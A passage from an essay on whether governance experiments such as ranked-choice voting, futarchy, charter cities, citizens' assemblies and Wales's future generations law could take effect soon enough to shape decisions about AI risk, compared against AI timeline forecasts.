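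In both contests, a plurality count of the same ballots would have elected the same person. Two of Alaska's three main statewide races in 2026 were decided without transferring any votes. Peltola won 50.1% of first choices in the Senate race (Gooding 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*), and the new governor also won a majority. The Senate count had attracted national attention because two of the candidates were named Dan Sullivan. Supporters of ranking said it would limit the damage from any confusion, since voters could rank both men, but Peltola's majority left that claim untested.

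The 2022 election is also a problem for the theory that ranking rewards broad appeal. The ballots show that Begich would have beaten either of his rivals in a two-way contest, but he was eliminated first. Like candidate C, he was acceptable to many voters, but too few ranked him first.

A new system may still matter by changing who runs and how they behave. *Alaskans Keep Their Model Election System* (Lee, 2024), an article from a think tank that supports the reform, credits Alaska's system with helping moderate Republicans such as Senator Lisa Murkowski and encouraging bipartisan majorities in the legislature. This is plausible, since a moderate who would lose a party primary can survive one that is open to everyone. But bipartisan coalitions had already governed Alaska's House of Representatives for several years before 2022. Without a comparison state, it is hard to separate the effect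 of the reform from that of Alaska's existing habit of forming coalitions, or the effect of ranked ballots from that of the open primary.

Researchers have made better comparisons elsewhere, with mixed results. Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey, in *Campaign Civility under Preferential and Plurality Voting* (2016), used a survey of over 2,000 people in cities with and without ranked ballots. About 5% of respondents in the ranked-choice cities said candidates had criticised each other a great deal, compared with roughly a quarter in the other cities. This makes sense, because candidates who want second-choice votes from a rival's supporters have a reason to be polite about that rival. But the survey covered only three ranked-choice cities in one election year, and a single nasty mayoral race can make a city look uncivil.

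The study most relevant to Alaska's open primary is *A Primary Cause of Partisanship?* (2014). McGhee and colleagues combined estimates of American state legislators' ideology, based largely on their voting records, with their states' primary rules to test whether opening primaries to voters outside the party produces more moderate legislators. They found that openness had little or no effect. Alaska's top-four version didn't yet exist, so they couldn't study it, and it might do more to produce moderates.

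### Do different laws follow?

The best-known evidence on how voting systems affect policy comes from comparing countries that use proportional representation with countries that don't. In *The Economic Effects of Constitutions* (2003), Persson and Tabellini used data from more than 80 democracies in the 1990s to estimate that electing legislators by plurality, instead of proportionally, reduces government spending by around 5% of GDP. The likely reason is that proportional systems produce more coalition governments, and each partner in a coalition wants money for its own supporters.

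An effect of this size would show that voting systems can change what governments do. But countries don't choose their systems at random. A society with strong labour unions, for example, might both adopt proportional representation and spend more on welfare, and economists have disputed whether Persson and Tabellini's methods account for this. Their result also doesn't show whether the extra spending is wise.

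New Zealand's parliament can be compared before and after the country changed its voting system. The share of women in parliament rose from 21% in 1993 to 29% in 1996, and more parties won seats. Before the change, one party with a majority in the single chamber could pass almost any law it liked. Since then, governments have nearly always needed another party's support.

This could help or hurt efforts to reduce AI risk. Suppose a government wants to halt a dangerous AI project within weeks. A single party with a majority could do it faster than a coalition whose smaller partner represents the region where the project's data centre is. If the government instead wanted to waive safety rules to attract an AI company, the same partner might usefully delay it. Which effect matters more depends on the decisions governments will face, and this is one reason a reform's long-run effects are hard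 to predict.

There are arguments but hardly any evidence for the last link in the chain, from different laws to safer AI. One of the two researchers at Founders Pledge wrote that he hadn't seen a convincing proposal connecting any specific general reform to important long-term issues. In the charity's account, voting reform eventually improves civilisation's "trajectory", which it treats as separate from preventing a catastrophe. The charity thought working directly on particular risks was probably more effective, especially if they are urgent.

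Its researchers nevertheless suggested that campaigns might be worth funding for even a 0.1% chance of a positive long-term influence, because they cost so little compared with what governments control. This is too generous, because the same campaign could also do long-term harm, as the researchers acknowledge elsewhere when they warn that a mistaken reform could stay locked in for years. If harm is about as likely as benefit, the low cost doesn't help. Even if benefit is more likely, the money might have done more in a campaign for a particular law on AI.

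### Lead time and the chance of adoption

Once voters approve a new system, they usually get to use it within about three years:

| Place | System | Adopted | First used |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Mixed-member proportional | 1993 | 1996 |
| Maine | Ranked-choice | 2016 | 2018 |
| Fargo | Approval | 2018 | 2020 |
| Alaska | Ranked-choice | 2020 | 2022 |
| St. Louis | Approval | 2020 | 2021 |
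| Washington, D.C. | Ranked-choice | 2024 | 2026 |
| Irvine | Ranked-choice | 2026 | 2028 (planned) |

Most of the lead time is spent building support before the vote and, afterwards, spreading the reform to places that make important decisions about AI. A friendly American city might elect a council under new rules within four or five years of a campaign starting, but city councils don't license AI developers or negotiate treaties. Congress could influence both more directly, but after 34 years of work by FairVote, only Maine and Alaska regularly elect members of Congress with ranked ballots. Together they have four senators and three representatives, or seven of the 535 voting members.

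A smaller country with one parliament can move faster. Judging by New Zealand, it would take about a decade to get from an official recommendation to the first election under the new system, plus however long the new parliament takes to pass a relevant law. Few such countries have leading AI companies to regulate, though they could still influence other countries by example or in international negotiations.

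The chance of adoption also depends on the level of government. It looks good for a well-chosen city whose state permits the change, but poor for a US state, where it is probably below Founders Pledge's upper limit of 50%, given the defeats of 2024. In the 19 states with bans, campaigners would generally have to overturn the ban first or find a constitutional way around it. Ohio's cities may have a way around it, because a 1951 court ruling lets them choose ranked-choice voting under their home-rule powers.

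## What have experiments in governance achieved?

Voting reformers have to win over a whole city or state before anyone can see their system at work. Wagner's other proposals can start smaller. A prediction market needs only a few hundred traders, and a ministry can hold a citizens' assembly in one afternoon. Honduras has tried charter cities, even though they need land and a willing host government, and Wales has tried laws on behalf of future generations, which need a legislature. Governments can easily ignore small experiments, so experiments should be judged by whether they changed any public decision.

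### Prediction markets and futarchy

An ordinary prediction market gives the probability of an event, but officials deciding whether to adopt a policy need to compare what would happen with and without it. Robin Hanson's futarchy makes this comparison with a pair of conditional markets.

Suppose a legislature has defined a national welfare index that runs from 0 to 100, and is considering a law to require safety tests for AI systems. An exchange runs two separate markets in a contract that will pay one dollar for each point on the index in 2030. The exchange will cancel and refund all trades in the first market if the law fails, and all trades in the second if it passes. If contracts sell for $62 in the first market and $60 in the second, traders expect the law to raise the index by two points, so under futarchy the law passes.

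A trader who thinks the index would reach 65 under the law can buy at $62. She expects to make $3 if the law passes and gets her money back if it doesn't. Her purchase also raises the price slightly, so her opinion influences the decision. Companies could use the same method. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* imagines Tesla's board comparing bets on the company's share price if it fires Elon Musk with bets on the price if it keeps him.

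Hanson first described futarchy in 2000. He argues that democracies often fail to use information that somebody already has, and that speculative markets are unusually good at collecting it. Traders lose money when they are wrong, while voters lose almost nothing by being badly informed. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, he recommends a single outcome measure for nearly all big decisions, with specialised measures only for decisions too small to affect it. He also replies that five of Suri's ten objections describe difficulties that any form of government would face.

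Vaintrob's *Issues with Futarchy*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, concentrates on difficulties that markets might make worse. One is choosing the index. An index of things that are easy to measure will leave out much of what people care about. Vaintrob gives the deliberately silly example of a law that makes people spend an hour a day handing each other $100 bills, which would pass if GDP counted for enough in the index. Adding a happiness survey would capture more, but would give companies a reason to bribe the pollsters.

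Traders also have little reason to correct errors about the distant future. A contract underpriced by 10% is a good investment if it pays out in a year, but a poor one if it pays out in twenty. Vaintrob therefore thinks a policy that raised welfare for twenty years and ruined the following hundred could pass, which is roughly what people fear from reckless AI development. She suggests the index could include an estimate of the chance of a global catastrophe in the next century, supplied by a panel or a second market, though she expects this to be hard to get right. Using a panel would also leave the most important question to experts, whose judgment the markets were supposed to improve on.

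Rich manipulators worry her less. Suppose a market has a $100,000 subsidy and well-informed traders will accept a 10% return. They should be willing to trade about $1 million to correct the price, so a manipulator has to spend at least that much to move it, and probably more, since a larger error attracts more traders. That would deter most people, but not an AI company that expected a safety law to cost it billions.

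An expert can sometimes profit by misleading the market, a subtler problem that Vaintrob takes from work by Chen and colleagues. Suppose a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is likelier to finish on time, and the markets give A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's real chance is 70%. If she is honest, the manager still hires B, the exchange cancels all the bets on A, and she earns nothing. But if she drives B's price below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert's bets on A pay off. This is mainly a danger in markets with few traders, and specialised questions about AI policy could easily attract few.

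*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* and *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* criticize the comparison of the two prices itself. The prices reflect how well a country does when it adopts a policy, which may differ from the policy's effect. Suppose the economy is equally likely to push the index to 70 or to 50, and building a monument would lower it by one point either way. If traders expect the monument to win approval only when the economy looks strong, they will pay $69 for the contract with the monument and $50 for the one without it. The monument is therefore approved, although it makes the country worse off. A larger market wouldn't remove this problem, because the traders are pricing their contracts correctly.

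Betting markets have grown enormously since Vaintrob wrote in 2021. Traders bet more than $3 billion on the 2024 American presidential election on the site Polymarket, and in October 2025 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in the company. Much of the recent growth has come from sport. But no national government uses conditional markets to choose its policies. American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market from 2010 to 2020, but it only gave analysts a second opinion. The closest example of working futarchy is MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation that since late 2023 has accepted or rejected proposals according to conditional prices of its own token. A token's price is far easier to measure than a nation's welfare, and holders who dislike a decision can sell.

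Hanson also helped design a market for the Pentagon that would have let traders bet on political instability in the Middle East. Two senators denounced it in July 2003 as a way to gamble on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. One answer to Wagner's question about why no country has embraced prediction markets is that many people find betting on disasters indecent. A market on AI catastrophe could be attacked for the same reason.

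Vaintrob was more hopeful about conditional markets that only inform voters. She also accepted that an experiment more likely to do harm than good can be worth trying if the people running it can stop it and will learn from it. An advisory market meets both conditions fairly well, but they may not be able to stop an experiment with a constitution that hands decisions to traders.

### Charter cities

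Charter cities are meant to improve government through competition. The economist Paul Romer proposed them in a 2009 talk. A host country sets aside thinly populated land and lets a new authority write the rules there on matters such as courts, schools and business permits. A private developer builds the city and shares control of its council. Since the developer profits when the land gains value, it has a reason to choose rules that attract residents and employers, who can leave if the rules turn out badly. Other governments can copy whatever worked.

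Advocates of governance experiments often point to Shenzhen, which had about 30,000 people when China made it a special economic zone. Over the next four decades, its population grew to more than 12 million and average income rose more than a hundredfold. Advocates say this success persuaded Chinese officials to liberalise the rest of the economy.

This kind of competition rewards a city for pleasing people who might move there. But most victims of a dangerous AI project would live elsewhere, so a city could get rich by hosting developers who wanted to escape another country's safety rules. Próspera, a small settlement on the Honduran island of Roatán, already competes on regulation. Companies there can follow the rules of various foreign countries or propose their own, and some have used this freedom to offer experimental medical treatments, including a gene therapy.

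Próspera, in Honduras, is the closest thing to a working charter city. Honduras first passed a law allowing such zones in 2011, but its Supreme Court struck the law down the following year. Congress passed a new version in 2013, after replacing four of the judges, and Próspera opened in 2020. Xiomara Castro then won the presidency after promising to abolish the zones, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to do so.

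Próspera's parent company responded with an arbitration claim for nearly $11 billion, about a third of Honduras's annual output. It argues that investment treaties and a promise of fifty years of legal stability protect the project. In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. Próspera disputed the ruling's effect and kept operating. In February 2025 the arbitrators rejected an early attempt by Honduras to have the claim dismissed. The party that created the zones returned to power in January 2026, but that doesn't by itself reverse the court's ruling.

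Eleven years after Romer's talk there was one small settlement, Próspera, and two years after that its host country was trying to close it. That attempt is the main public decision Próspera has influenced. Investors had put money into Próspera because they were guaranteed unusually stable rules, but the guarantee depended on the same national politics that the project was supposed to escape.

Schukraft and Bernard were sceptical of charter cities even before Honduras voted to abolish the zones. In *Intervention report charter cities*, a 2021 study for Rethink Priorities, they called Próspera a "charter town" and thought no true charter city yet existed. The closest large body of evidence came from special economic zones, which usually have looser trade and tax rules but not their own courts. On average, these zones don't grow faster than the countries around them, and no particular set of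 policies seems to distinguish the successful ones. If planners can't reliably design a good economic zone, they are unlikely to do better with a charter city, which is more complicated.

In their model, charter cities had an average return of 127 times the investment over fifty years, but also a 40–50% chance of a negative return. The average is high because there is a 5% chance of a return above 1,000 times. A funder who expects most projects to fail, as Wagner does, might accept those odds. But the model mostly counts economic growth.

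Schukraft and Bernard thought the value of learning from experiments, which is closer to what Wagner wants, might be large, but they found no thorough argument that it was. Planning a city would take years, and building it could take a decade or more. It would then need to run for at least another decade before anyone could fairly judge the results. Each city would cost $500 million to $10 billion, so there would be few to compare, and they would differ in too many ways for observers to tell which rules had mattered.

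A successful charter city might not persuade the governments that most need persuading, either. South Korea's prosperity hasn't convinced North Korea to liberalise, and a leader who agrees to host a charter city probably already believes in its policies. Schukraft and Bernard thought reform zones in existing places could provide most of the same lessons sooner. In a scheme under discussion in Vanuatu, for instance, national law would apply by default and private managers could change selected parts of it.

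### Ireland's citizens' assembly

Citizens' assemblies have a much better record of affecting national decisions. Organisers select members at random, usually adjusting for age, sex and region, and give them time to question experts and debate before they vote on recommendations. Members don't face election, so they can take up subjects that frighten politicians, but in nearly every case they can only advise.

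The best-known example comes from Ireland, whose constitution had banned almost all abortions since 1983. In 2016 the parliament established an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, which first met that October and spent five weekends on abortion. In April 2017, 64% of the members voted to recommend that abortion be legal regardless of the reason. A parliamentary committee studied the proposals, and the government held a referendum on 25 May 2018, in which about 66% of voters chose to remove the ban. Parliament legalised abortion that December, about 26 months after the assembly first met.

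John's *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* credits the assembly with prompting the referendum and substantially shaping Ireland's climate plan. The assembly deserves part of the credit for the referendum. Campaigners had been pressing for a vote for years and opinion had already moved far in their favour, so Ireland might well have removed the ban eventually without it. But many politicians had expected a more limited change, and the assembly gave them early evidence that ordinary citizens would go further after hearing both sides.

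The same assembly's proposals on fixed-term parliaments and the way Ireland holds referendums led to nothing comparable. A later assembly on gender equality recommended changes to the constitution's wording on family and care. The government put its own versions to voters in March 2024 and lost both referendums, with about 68% and 74% against. An assembly can give politicians the confidence to act without guaranteeing that the public will agree with them.

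For AI, then, an assembly would probably help most if politicians already wanted to restrict a dangerous project but feared that voters would object. It would help much less if the main obstacle was opposition from AI companies or a rival government. Assemblies do seem able to discuss technical subjects civilly. John reports that 98% of members of Britain's climate assembly said they had understood almost everything the others in their groups said, and that 94% felt respected when people disagreed with them. These are the members' own impressions, and civil discussion doesn't guarantee good advice.

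### Taiwan's assembly and the anti-fraud law

Taiwan appears to have gone from an assembly to a law in under four months. If the assembly caused the law, institutional experiments can work quickly enough to matter even if dangerous AI is only a few years away.

The problem was online fraud, including advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, organisers sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 usable replies. They chose a sample that matched the population by age, sex and region, and 447 people took part on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. Participants met online in 44 groups, 12 of them for people who worked in the digital sector. They discussed how large platforms and the government should deal with misleading AI-generated content,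 and they put questions to experts. They also answered a survey before and after the event.

Taiwan's Cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud bills on 9 May and the legislature passed the main one on 12 July, as Taipei Times (2024) reported. The law required advertising platforms to remove fraudulent advertisements and to label those that used AI-generated images of people.

Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the assembly, has promoted this as a model for other countries. Tang said in one speech that support from over 85% of participants "convinced the parliament", and in another described the process as "From broad listening to law in two months". The law took almost four months from the assembly, about two of which were spent in the legislature after the Cabinet approved the bills.

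Tang's account leaves out how much work the government had already done. On 21 March, two days before the assembly met, the interior ministry said it was drafting a special anti-fraud law and would send it to the legislature by the end of April. Taipei Times (2024) described it as a bill against generative-AI fraud, so even the concern with AI predated the assembly. The Ministry of Justice traces the government's anti-fraud strategy to July 2022 and lists five other laws that Taiwan amended before the Cabinet approved the new bill. Yu (2024), in *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, a study of the country's response to foreign disinformation, likewise says that priorities shifted fundamentally towards fighting fraud in 2022. Measured from 2022, the lead time was about two years.

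The public support that Tang describes existed before the discussion and fell slightly afterwards. Support for large fines for platforms fell from about 90% of participants to 85.5%, and support for suspending offending AI systems fell from about 90% to 83.5%. Legislators would have learned much the same from an ordinary opinion poll. Participants were also unusually well educated, with about 88% having at least a college degree, and fewer than 1% of the people who received a text message sent back a usable reply.

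The discussion did change minds on a question that got less attention. The share of participants who wanted platforms to reveal the algorithms they use to analyse content fell from 83% before the discussion to 56% afterwards. An ordinary poll would miss this sort of change. The result suggests that an assembly could help a government discover which popular measures people would abandon once they had heard the objections.

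The assembly may still have made the law easier to pass. Officials met international technology companies on 17 April and discussed the participants' concerns, and the companies were positive about letting the government test their AI models. Lo (2024), a law professor, noted that the legislature passed the package without much debate. But *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs published straight after the assembly, gave the next step as a meeting about how to evaluate AI systems and didn't mention an anti-fraud law.

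Taiwan's experience is therefore strong evidence that an assembly needn't delay a government that has already decided to act. It is much weaker evidence that an assembly can get a reluctant government to act within months, which reformers who fear short timelines would need.

The law itself seems to have done some good. The Ministry of Digital Affairs found about 77,000 high-risk financial advertisements a week at the peak in 2024 and about 390 a week in June 2026. Advertisements impersonating people fell by 98% over the same period. These figures come from the ministry's own scans, and criminals may have moved to places it doesn't scan. But reported losses to fraud were also 71% lower in July 2026 than in August 2024, and the number of cases was 43% lower, according to UDN's *Meta 公布2026上半年在台打詐成果 主動移除台灣逾310萬則詐騙廣告* (2026), a Taiwanese news article on Meta's efforts against fraud. Platforms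 and the police had also introduced their own measures, so not all of the improvement is due to the law.

Enforcement has been mild. UDN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成* describes two fines of NT$5 million (about US$150,000) each on Meta in August 2026, one for failing to disclose AI-generated images of people in advertising. SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」* reports opposition politicians' complaint the next month that fines averaged only NT$31,000 per case, while the public had lost NT$164.3 billion to fraud in two years.

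The law has so far become stricter. In November 2025 the Cabinet proposed harsher penalties and a lower threshold for large-scale fraud, from NT$5 million to NT$1 million (Taipei Times, 2025). By the end of the year the legislature had passed amendments and urged the digital ministry to supervise advertising platforms more closely (Taipei Times, 2025). It helps that fraud has millions of angry victims and that nobody reputable defends it. A law restricting AI developers would have fewer visible beneficiaries and much richer opponents.

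### Wales's law for future generations

John and MacAskill wanted official bodies to speak for people who can't yet vote. Wales has tried a version of this since its legislature passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015. *Why UK needs a Future Generations Bill*, by Killoh and Paul, explains that the Act requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, to work with communities and each other, and to prevent persistent problems. An independent commissioner advises these bodies and can review what they do and recommend changes, but can't overrule them.

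The Labour Party promised a law on sustainable development before the 2011 Welsh election, and the duties in the resulting Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act began in April 2016. The best-known decision associated with the Act came in June 2019, when the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The first future generations commissioner, Sophie Howe, had argued that the road was inconsistent with the Act, but a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford said the road cost too much and that he would have refused it on environmental grounds anyway. The Act may have strengthened those grounds, but a government short of money could have cancelled the road without it.

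The Auditor General for Wales, whose staff examine how public bodies apply the Act, concluded in 2025 that it had made some difference but wasn't driving the system-wide change its supporters had intended. This is roughly what one would expect from a duty to consider the future, since an official can consider it sincerely and still do what she would have done anyway, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the duty affected her choice.

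The Act has at least lasted longer than the more powerful bodies in Hungary and Israel. Its weakness may be part of the reason, since ministers have little to gain by repealing a law that can't stop them. Labour also led the Welsh government throughout the Act's first decade, so the Act did not face a hostile government in that time.

Campaigners have tried to extend the idea to the whole United Kingdom. Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue*, championed a bill that reached the House of Lords in October 2019 and the House of Commons the following March. Thomas (2020), in *Back to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, reports that it had sponsors from all the major parties but not the government's support. The Lords debated a version in June 2021, and Bird introduced the bill again on 8 July 2022, according to Bird (2022), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes*.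 None of these versions became law.

An early draft of the UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL]* would have given public bodies specific duties. After a public consultation on national goals, they would have had to set and meet wellbeing objectives, publish assessments of their effects on future generations and account for their spending on prevention. The draft also provided for a forecasting report and a national Commission for Future Generations.

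Watkins (2021), in *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill [HL] Debate*, supported the bill's principles but questioned whether so much detail could constrain the government of the day and later ones. Larks and Myers (2022), in *Concerns with the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, shared its aims but thought the draft could significantly damage welfare in both the short and the long term.

That might happen in AI policy. Suppose a British government wanted to create an agency with power to shut down dangerous AI projects. If ministers first had to assess the agency against a long list of social, economic and environmental goals, an AI company could challenge the assessment in court and delay the agency by a year or more. The procedure could equally delay a government that wanted to weaken safety rules. Supporters of the bill were counting on it to slow down bad decisions more often than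 good ones, but the evidence from Wales doesn't settle whether it would.

In the table below, lead time runs from the starting point shown to the first result.

| Experiment | Lead time | Scale reached | Public decision changed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futarchy | No government decision in 26 years since Hanson's proposal | A cryptocurrency organisation | None | The Pentagon dropped a related market within a day of senators' objections |
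| Próspera | 11 years from Romer's talk to opening | One small settlement | None copied elsewhere | Congress voted to abolish the zones after two years |
| Irish assembly on abortion | 19 months from first meeting to referendum | National constitution | Yes, though opinion was already moving | Still in force |
| Taiwanese assembly | Under 4 months from assembly to law | National law | Doubtful, since officials were already drafting the bill | Legislators strengthened the law in 2025 |
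| Welsh Act | 4 years from Act to motorway decision | Public bodies across Wales | Possibly the motorway | In force since 2016 |
| UK bill | No result since 2019 | Debate in the House of Lords | None | Never became law |

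## Would reforms arrive in time?

Ireland's assembly on abortion led to a referendum within 19 months, while New Zealand needed about ten years to get from an official report to an election under new rules. Whether reforms that take this long would arrive in time for AI depends on when people will make the decisive choices about it, such as whether to build a system they may be unable to control.

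Let L be a reform's lead time and T the time from now until the decisive choices. The reform can affect those choices only if T is longer than L. Nobody knows T, so the reform's expected benefit is:

P(T > L) × (the benefit if the reform arrives in time)

Here P(T > L) is the probability that T is longer than L. Suppose a new electoral system would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points if it arrived in time, but has only a 10% chance of doing so. Its expected benefit is 0.2 percentage points, a tenth of what it would be if the reform were certain to arrive in time. The reform could still be worth supporting if doing so took few enough resources.

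T is harder to pin down than L. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, separates several dates that people treat as one in discussions of AI timelines, including when an AI system first has some particular ability, when it first has some effect on the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. Decisive choices must come before the point of no return, but some could come after the first powerful system. A treaty against building such a system has to come first, while rules about who may use it could come later. Forecasters mostly predict abilities, which are easier to define, so their dates are only a rough guide to T.

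### What forecasters expect

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly takes over the work of improving itself. One milestone it tracks is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives two median dates for this milestone: mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, and mid-2030 from his colleague Eli Lifland.

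By November their predicted dates were much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had thought it only 50% likely before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

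They changed their minds mainly because of a study of the AI company Anthropic. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks there, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researchers estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of capabilities (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under even their most aggressive forecasting model less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4%.

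Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Evidence from other companies suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. AI succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if the length of task that AI can handle in real work doubled every four months,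 it would reach the benchmark estimate in under two years. But Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so the gap has been widening.

The longest timeline among the prominent forecasts comes from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May, before the Anthropic study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance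 by 2065. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Because the experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century, their answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s.

The two groups disagree partly because they are forecasting different things. An automated coder could exist for years before AI outperformed professionals in every desk job. But definitions don't explain the whole disagreement. AI that can automate all white-collar work is at least as demanding a milestone as the panel's AGI, and Lifland and colleagues think it could easily arrive before 2028, whereas the median expert thought even 2039 was rather early for AGI.

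Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that AI wouldn't solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't finished checking the proof.

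People with short timelines have changed their minds a lot too. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, but a few months later the group moved its dates earlier. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, thought AGI could be five to ten years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he has since cut this to two or three. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none seemed especially reliable.

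| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Hassabis | 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

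### Putting numbers on the mismatch

A simple formula turns a median forecast into rough odds for a reform. Let m be the median number of years until the decisive choices. If the choices haven't come yet, assume that the chance of their coming in the next year is always the same. Then:

P(T > L) = 2^(−L/m)

The probability halves every m years, and the table applies this to three lead times. A median of 4 years is roughly Lifland's April forecast for an automated coder, 24 years is the expert panel's forecast for AGI, and 1 year is close to the November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. None of these forecasts is about when the decisive choices will be made, so the numbers are only an illustration.

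| Lead time | m = 1 | m = 4 | m = 24 | Equal weight on 4 and 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 71% | 94% | 83% |
| 5 years | 3% | 42% | 87% | 64% |
| 15 years | 0.003% | 7% | 65% | 36% |

If median forecasts of 4 and 24 years are equally credible, a reform that takes 15 years has about a 36% chance of arriving in time. About nine-tenths of that chance comes from the possibility that the longer forecast is right. Averaging the two medians first, to get 14 years, would wrongly put the chance at 48%.

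Shortening a reform's lead time matters much more if AI is coming soon. If the median time until AI arrives is 4 years, cutting the lead time from 15 years to 5 makes the reform about six times as likely to arrive first. If the median is 24 years, the same cut raises the chance by only a third. If the median is 1 year, even the five-year reform has almost no chance of arriving in time.

A constant yearly chance is unrealistic, though. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead gave an automated coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A constant yearly chance that matched his 60% would give about 90% by 2035. A reform that takes effect in 2035 is therefore about twice as likely to arrive before the automated coder under Halstead's forecast, at 20% rather than 10%. His forecast makes sense, because if AI hasn't automated coding by 2030,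 it may have run into an unforeseen obstacle.

If the expert panel is right, the formula also slightly understates the chance that reforms would arrive in time. With a median of 24 years, it gives a 31% chance of AGI by 2039, whereas the experts gave 25%, or 20% after allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

In another respect, the formula overstates reform's chances, because a reform has to remain in force as well as arrive in time. Suppose a reform takes five years to affect decisions about AI and a legislature repeals it seven years later. If the median time until the decisive choices is 24 years, the chance that they fall within those seven years is about 16%, compared with the 87% in the table.

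### Institutions after the first powerful systems

Reformers can reply that governments will still have a lot to decide after a company builds the first automated coder. They may have to choose who can use such systems, how far companies may let AI design its own successors, and what to do after an accident. If important choices continue for ten years after the first automated coder arrives, a reform that takes 15 years will be in time for some of them as long as the coder is at least five years away. With a median of 4 years until the coder arrives, those ten years raise the reform's chance of being in time from 7% to 42%. If the choices continue for only one year, the chance rises to 9%.

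Most people with short timelines expect the interval to be brief, since AI that can do research can help build better AI. thezvi expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all white-collar work. In its August update, the AI Futures Project considers it quite unlikely that five years or more would separate an automated coder from AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, once AI's ability to speed up chip design and production is included. Halstead allowed for unknown bottlenecks that could prevent the very fastest transitions, but only by setting a minimum of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

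So this reply does least to reassure people who expect powerful AI soon, though they have the most reason to worry that reforms will come too late. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2027 will usually also expect the important choices to be over soon afterwards. Someone who expects it in 2050 may expect a longer transition, but had less reason to worry in the first place.

A ten-year transition might also feel much shorter to the governments going through it. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025) cites an argument by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, so officials might have months to make decisions that used to take years. A citizens' assembly that already had staff, a legal mandate and public trust might be very useful then, but a country that started designing one after the first crisis would probably finish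 too late.

### Would slowing AI give reforms time?

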